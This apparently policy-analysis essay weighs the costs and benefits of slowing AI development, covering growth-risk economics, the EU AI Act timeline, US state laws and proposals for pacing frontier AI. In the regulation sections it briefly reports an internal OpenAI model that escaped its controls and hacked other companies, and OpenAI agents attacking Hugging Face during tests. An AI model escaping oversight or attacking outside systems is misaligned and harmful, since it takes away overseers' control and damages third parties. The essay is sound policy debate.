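Economists have studied the same problem for technology as a whole, which makes people richer but also creates new dangers. In their working paper "Existential Risk and Growth", Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner separate danger that accumulates with time from danger that comes with progress, and Gan makes the same distinction. If most of the danger comes from time spent at a risky stage of technology, faster growth is safer because the world gets through that stage sooner. Bostrom describes an earlier version by Aschenbrenner, which suggests that humanity is in a "time of perils", able to build weapons that could end civilisation but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Growth would then help by shortening the dangerous period and paying for safety.

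Gan starts from the same accounting and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion because, in his model, safety comes from months of research rather than wealth. His version seems to fit an 18-month period better, because a society that suddenly became much richer would need years to turn its wealth into better institutions and defences. Over several decades, the growth argument is stronger, and it gives people who favour a long pause a reason to keep the rest of the economy growing during it.

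Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, considers a society that can use AI to grow quickly but runs a constant risk of extinction as long as it does. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Suppose that AI raises growth by 10% a year, that using it carries a 1% risk of extinction a year, and that people value a year of life at six times what they now consume in a year. They should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the extra growth no longer makes up for the risk:

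- If doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount of happiness, they should continue for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction.
- If each doubling adds half as much as the last, they should stop after four or five years, having accepted about 4%.

This technical assumption could change the acceptable risk eightfold. If AI also helps people live longer, the acceptable risk rises a great deal, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Bostrom's high limits come mainly from this effect.

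### How much risk is a year worth?

A simple way to compare these views is to ask how much a year of delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, bases his answer on the other risks that an aligned superintelligence could remove. He guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future), and that each year of alignment research lowers this chance by about one percentage point.

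McAleese takes his estimates of the other risks from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord gives natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century, and nuclear war and climate change about 1 in 1,000 each. Together with other environmental damage and natural pandemics, these come to roughly 0.003 percentage points a year, about 1/300 of the one-point reduction in AI risk that McAleese thinks a year of research would bring. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other new technologies are much larger, adding up to about 9% over the century, or 0.09 points a year if spread evenly. On this view, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 points. McAleese's estimate of one point is well above that, but it is a guess.

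In the discussion under *Winning the power to lose* (KatjaGrace, 2025), a commenter who appears to be the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put his own figure at about 0.1 points of existential risk per year of delay. He assumed that the United States was already taking strong action on safety, and most of his figure came from the worry that a war or another shock during the delay might leave worse people in charge of AI. Without such shocks, his figure was 0.002 points. Another commenter thought even 0.1 was far from what most people want, and guessed that society would accept about 0.01.

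A figure of 0.002 points implies great concern for future generations. For people alive today, a 0.002% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to about 165,000 deaths, slightly fewer than occur on an ordinary day. Someone who cared only about present lives and expected superintelligence to prevent nearly all deaths would accept a year's delay only if it lowered the risk by at least 0.76 points.

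The table shows how many points a 12-month pause at the start would gain under Gan's formula, for three levels of risk and two levels of research productivity.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Points gained at Gan's fitted productivity | Points gained at a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35 | 2.9 |
| 25% | 15 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 3.1 | 0.4 |

Five of the six results are above 0.76, so the pause would be worthwhile even for someone who counts only present lives. In the sixth, which combines a low risk with slow research, the answer depends on whether future generations count. Much of the moral disagreement therefore affects the decision only if the risk is around 5% or less, or if safety research is very unproductive. Evidence on how much safety research reduces the danger would do more to settle whether a year's pause is worthwhile than further argument about the value of the future.

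These gains depend on the dangerous capability arriving a year later. If rivals carry on and it arrives only a month later, researchers gain roughly a month, but people also wait only a month longer for the cures. A pause that causes less delay is therefore less useful, but its benefits don't shrink much relative to its harms unless a less careful developer takes the lead.

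## Does regulation catch up when capabilities are delayed?

Laws are safeguards too, and legislators don't need the newest model to write them. If they kept working at the same speed while AI companies slowed down, each month of delay would give them another month to regulate before new capabilities arrived. But legislators may relax when the danger looks further off, or wait until something frightens them, in which case the slowdown would delay regulation as well.

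### Sixty-three months in Brussels

The European Union's AI Act is a good case for measuring how long lawmaking takes, because legislators were still working on it when ChatGPT came out. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft in April 2021 after consulting experts for three years. Deccan Herald's *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms* reports that Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's head of digital policy, called the draft "future-proof". The draft regulated AI by its use, with strict duties for software that screens job applicants but not for spam filters, and it did not mention the kind of model behind ChatGPT.

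The later dates in the table come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and most of the earlier ones come from *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* by Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024). A general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, is one that people can use for many different tasks.

| Step | Date | Months since the proposal | Months since ChatGPT |
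|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT comes out | November 2022 | 19 | 0 |
| Parliament adopts its version, with rules for the models behind chatbots | June 2023 | 26 | 6.5 |
| Negotiators agree on a final text | December 2023 | 32 | 12 |
| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 | 20 |
| Duties begin for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 51 | 32 |
| The Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 63 | 44 |
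| Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | December 2027 | 79 | 60 |
| Duties begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2028 | 87 | 68 |

AI changed a great deal in the 44 months between ChatGPT's release and the start of enforcement. By Lee's rounded figures, METR's time horizon doubled more than ten times between the first ChatGPT and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out six months before the Commission could impose fines.

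Only the first 12 of those 44 months went into deciding what the law should say. Formal adoption took eight more, companies then had a year to prepare, and for another year the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. Almost three-quarters of the lag therefore came after the political agreement. Companies need some time to comply, but a legislature that wanted to shorten the lag could save more months after the agreement than by reaching it sooner.

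The dates in the last two rows were originally earlier. The duties for hiring, credit and similar uses were due to begin in August 2026, and those for products a year later. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that businesses were worried about the first date because the EU still lacked enough technical standards and guidelines. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Commission proposed an amending law in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026. That was six days before the first duties would have started. The law postponed the product duties by 12 months and the others by 16, which is four doublings at a rate of one every four months.

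This safeguard was delayed by more than a year even though no slowdown in AI had eased the pressure on the people preparing it. The amending law shows that the EU can legislate in eight months when it has a deadline, though the law mainly granted more time. From December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. A narrow ban like this needs far less technical preparation than duties for every employer that uses AI in hiring.

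### Faster laws in American states

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in September 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, 37 months after ChatGPT's release. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a law that requires audits.

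California moved faster than the EU partly because its law requires less. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require frontier companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, notes that both laws cover models a company uses internally, but says neither would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had escaped its controls and hacked other companies. Mowshowitz adds that companies can write one document to satisfy the law and follow a different one in practice. He points to Anthropic, which wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy.

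### Too early to know, too late to control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to regulate a technology. While it is new, governments can change its course fairly easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what rules it needs. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

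EU policymakers were discussing how to regulate general-purpose AI before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The Future of Life Institute warned the Commission in August 2021 that its draft AI Act did not deal with such systems. Slovenia raised the issue that November while it chaired the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, and France developed the idea in 2022. Volpicelli (2023), in *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI*, described lawmakers rethinking the draft, which makes it look like a clear case of a rule that came too early. Uuk (2026), who works at the Future of Life Institute, calls that story incomplete in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*.

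Uuk helped shape the rules he is defending, but his account is supported by that of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who advised the Commission. Russell told the reporters who wrote the Deccan Herald article that he had sent back 20 pages of comments on the draft, objecting that its list of high-risk uses left out most AI systems. Some people did have the knowledge that Collingridge says is missing early on, but they could not get enough legislators to act on it until ChatGPT made the problem clear.

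The other half of the dilemma was visible by autumn 2023. France, Germany and Italy opposed strict rules for general-purpose models because they feared for their own start-ups. Large technology companies had been lobbying for longer. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group critical of the industry, says the companies had tried to shift responsibility onto the businesses that use their models, and that the Council postponed the hard questions after this pressure. In December the negotiators needed 36 hours to reach a compromise.

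Collingridge advised preferring decisions that can be corrected later, and the AI Act follows this advice in places. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice, which the EU can revise without passing a new law. The Act also presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, and the Commission can change that threshold by itself. It may have to, because only a few models had passed the threshold when negotiators settled on it in 2023, and Epoch AI counted 33 in 2025.

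Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the wider difficulty that technology changes faster than the law. The term is older than the campaign to pace AI and means something different, but people now propose pacing AI partly as a way to solve the pacing problem. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

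### Does the law wait for an alarm?

A slowdown helps a legislature catch up only if it has already started to act. Suppose a legislature needs 24 months from the moment it becomes alarmed until a law takes effect. At the normal pace of progress, an alarming AI system appears in month 6 and a really dangerous one in month 18, so the law takes effect in month 30, a year after the dangerous system appears.

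The table compares that legislature with one that will have its law ready in month 30 whatever happens. All the numbers are invented.

| Slowdown | Alarming system | Dangerous system | Months without a law, if legislators wait for the alarm | Months without a law, if they follow the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 | 12 |
| AI stops for six months before the alarm | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 | 6 |
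| AI stops for six months after the alarm | Month 6 | Month 24 | 6 | 6 |
| AI advances at half speed throughout | Month 12 | Month 36 | 0 | Ready 6 months early |

If legislators act only after an alarming event, a six-month pause before that event gives them no extra time to prepare, because the event, the law and the danger all come six months later. In the notation of the preparation gap, *r* equals *p*. If the pause comes after the event, they gain the full six months. Slowing progress throughout also helps these legislators, because it lengthens the time between the event and the danger. This is an argument for limiting the pace of AI instead of pausing it early.

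In 2023 the EU behaved mostly like the second legislature. ChatGPT changed the AI Act's contents more than its timing. The legislative process had begun years before ChatGPT, and the end of the parliamentary term set its deadline. In late November, Fortune (2023) reported that the talks might well run into 2024, which would be a bad time for careful legislation because of the European elections in June. The negotiators finished eleven days later.

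The Berkman Klein Center (2023) at Harvard considers it fortunate that ChatGPT came out while the European Parliament was still deliberating on the AI Act. If it had come out two years later, legislators would have had more time to prepare but less reason to do so. The Act would still have covered general-purpose AI, because the Council had already agreed on some duties for it. But the rules would probably have been weaker, and legislators would have had to reopen a finished law to strengthen them.

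In the United States, ChatGPT drew attention to AI but did not lead to legislation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used to speak to a handful of congressional aides in Washington, but after ChatGPT the room was full. In July 2023, the leading companies made voluntary safety commitments, and Amodei (2023) warned a Senate subcommittee that serious risks might arrive in two to three years. President Biden issued an executive order on AI that October. Three years after Amodei's warning, Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI.

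The incidents of summer 2026 are a second test. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in mid-July, and on 2 August the Commission gained its power to fine the developers of general-purpose models. Legislators had set that date in 2024, so the new power was not a response to the attack. A group representing small technology companies described Europe's response to the attack as silence (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

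American politicians reacted more. President Trump signed his order on screening frontier models about two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, so an executive can act quickly when alarmed. Congress is slower. Members introduced an incident-reporting bill in June, before the attack, and the broader FRONTIER Act followed in July, but neither has become law. Anton Leicht, who studies the politics of AI at the Carnegie Endowment, predicted this delay in a summer interview (Schneider, *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*). He thought legislators would avoid attention until the midterm elections in November, see how much voters had cared about AI, and then feel they had to act in 2027.

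In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin believes that two events did the most to build support for action in Congress: the hacking of Hugging Face and the September resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned as he left that AI could kill everyone. Incidents like these seem to determine how many politicians want a law, but when they can pass it depends on elections.

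For Europe, *r* looks close to zero for dates, while for the United States it is probably well above zero. If the date of American law shifts by half as much as the arrival of alarming systems, *r* is half of *p*, and legislators there gain only half as much time as a slowdown delays the danger.

### What legislators could prepare

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law, which would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them:

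1. **Risk assessments.** Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and report serious incidents.
2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed firms test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, as supervisors do in banks.
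4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** This is the 60- to 90-day waiting period, with safety work exempt.
5. **Pacing.** Companies may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds until their safety has improved to match. A qualified agency sets the thresholds, and Amodei suggests no figures.

He also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed. That is a change from June, when Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepted that a federal law could override state rules on the specific safety matters it covered. In the United States, only states have frontier AI laws, so a weak federal law that overrode them could leave the country with less regulation than it has now.

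The AI Futures Project supports the first three principles. On the fifth, Lifland would rather cap the compute companies use for AI research than block models by capability. He says nobody can yet assess risk well enough to avoid disputes over which models to block. He would still give the government the power to block them, because he trusts the companies' judgment less. Mowshowitz likes the first two principles but doubts that they would constrain companies, since the big ones already test their models and a determined company could write a risk report that satisfies the rules and reveals little.

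A testing requirement also works only if the agency behind it has enough capacity to carry it out. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) commented on a proposed framework under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would evaluate every frontier model before release. A company could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, so an understaffed agency would let models through by default. IFP recommends 184 staff for CAISI and a budget of at least $84 million a year. The EU's AI Office had 145 staff when its enforcement powers began, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. Hiring and training such people takes a year or two, so it is one of the best uses of extra time, and a government can start before deciding what to restrict.

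IFP's version of pacing is a set of "if-then" rules. The government would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute from that research to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, making models safer or making society more resilient. AI might still improve much faster under these rules than it does today. IFP argues that CAISI should draft the rules but doesn't claim that present risks justify using them.

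This would change the table above more than a pause would. If most of the drafting is finished before the alarm, and the law needs only six months after it instead of 24, the law is ready in month 12. That is six months before the dangerous system arrives, without any slowdown in AI. But the thresholds don't exist yet. People who disagree about whether AI research will speed up dramatically might accept a threshold that they expect never to matter, as IFP hopes, but somebody still has to choose the number and measure whether a company has reached it.

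Leicht worries about what happens if nobody prepares. In his November essay he predicts that politicians will try to slow AI at some point, either because they hear about self-improving AI or because incidents continue. If they ask for a clever way to do it and nobody has one, he expects them to shut down a company or two, ban new models, or simply tell the chief executives that self-improvement is now illegal. He thinks three methods are worth preparing:

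- **Input limits** restrict the resources that go into making AI better, as a cap on research compute does. They are easy to measure and to agree on, but fairly easy to game.
- **Safety gates** stop development until a model meets a standard. Amodei's fifth principle is one.
- **Speed limits** allow only so much progress in a given time. A waiting period is a mild example.

He would combine all three in sequence. He also separates pacing from safety legislation, because slower progress gives defenders and institutions time to adapt even if companies face no other legal requirements. On this view, people who want AI to flourish should support pacing, since a government that feels overtaken is more likely to seize control of the industry. His concern about speed is realistic, since even the EU's eight-month amendment took about five times as long as the median leading model stays at the top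 of Epoch AI's index.

Wiblin makes a similar case for drafting early. He expects that after another serious incident, the legislators who respond will know much less about AI than those who work on it today and will want a simple message such as "ban superintelligence". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders already have a bill to do that, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Legislation written calmly beforehand is more likely to work than legislation written in the week after a disaster.

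### If adoption sets the pace

Counting doublings may exaggerate how far behind the law is. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI affects society only as fast as people adopt it, which is much slower than models improve. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working around it. If AI spreads like that, legislators have years to watch its effects and adjust, and delaying the next model would help them little.

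Some business experience supports this. PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* quotes Maya Mikhailov, who runs an AI company, saying that most of her industry's corporate customers don't use the latest models. Slower development of frontier models wouldn't change what those customers do.

But the argument works much better for some harms than for others. An algorithm can discriminate against job applicants on a large scale only after many employers have bought it. The EU's postponed duties mostly concern harms of this sort, so counting the 16-month postponement as four doublings makes it sound worse than it is. The attack on Hugging Face needed no adoption, because it happened during OpenAI's own tests. Criminals also adopt new capabilities quickly. Ben Colman, whose company detects deepfakes, told PYMNTS that these turn up in fraud against banks' call centres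 about three to six months after release. The risks of hacking, biological weapons and loss of control grow as fast as capabilities do, and proposals for slowing AI are about these risks.

### Incumbents and the veto

Another objection is that a slowdown would protect the companies already ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argued after Amodei's essay that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and then shut others out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reports his complaint that Amodei doesn't say how to keep regulators honest. Mikhailov adds that companies that slow down save billions of dollars in training costs while still selling existing models, and that new regulation could hurt the cheaper open and Chinese models that undercut them.

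The financial motive is real, and it gives legislators good reason not to adopt a company's draft. How much the rules would favour incumbents depends on their design. Amodei's rules would exempt small companies, but a start-up trying to reach the frontier would have to pay for audits and evaluators that its rivals can afford more easily. A cap on the share of compute used for research seems less harmful to newcomers, particularly if it applies only above a certain size. The complaint about regulators is partly unfair, since Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. But he doesn't explain how to keep that process free of political pressure, and IFP makes resistance to misuse one of its five tests for any new rule.

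The biggest obstacle in the United States is that the federal government doesn't want to slow down. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But President Trump has rejected a slowdown, and he can veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. According to Wiblin, Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House from January, so even if they all voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

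Wiblin thinks whistleblower protection and a requirement to secure model weights might win that many votes, and that Congress could attach funding for CAISI to a budget bill that Trump would find hard to veto. He doubts that rules strong enough to slow the companies would pass without another shock at least as big as the last ones. If he is right, no federal law on pacing will pass until there is such a shock or a new president takes office in January 2029. January 2029 is almost 26 months after Amodei's essay, or more than six doublings at the recent rate. Wiblin wants California to act in the meantime. A state law can take effect within a few months of the governor's signature, as SB 53 did.
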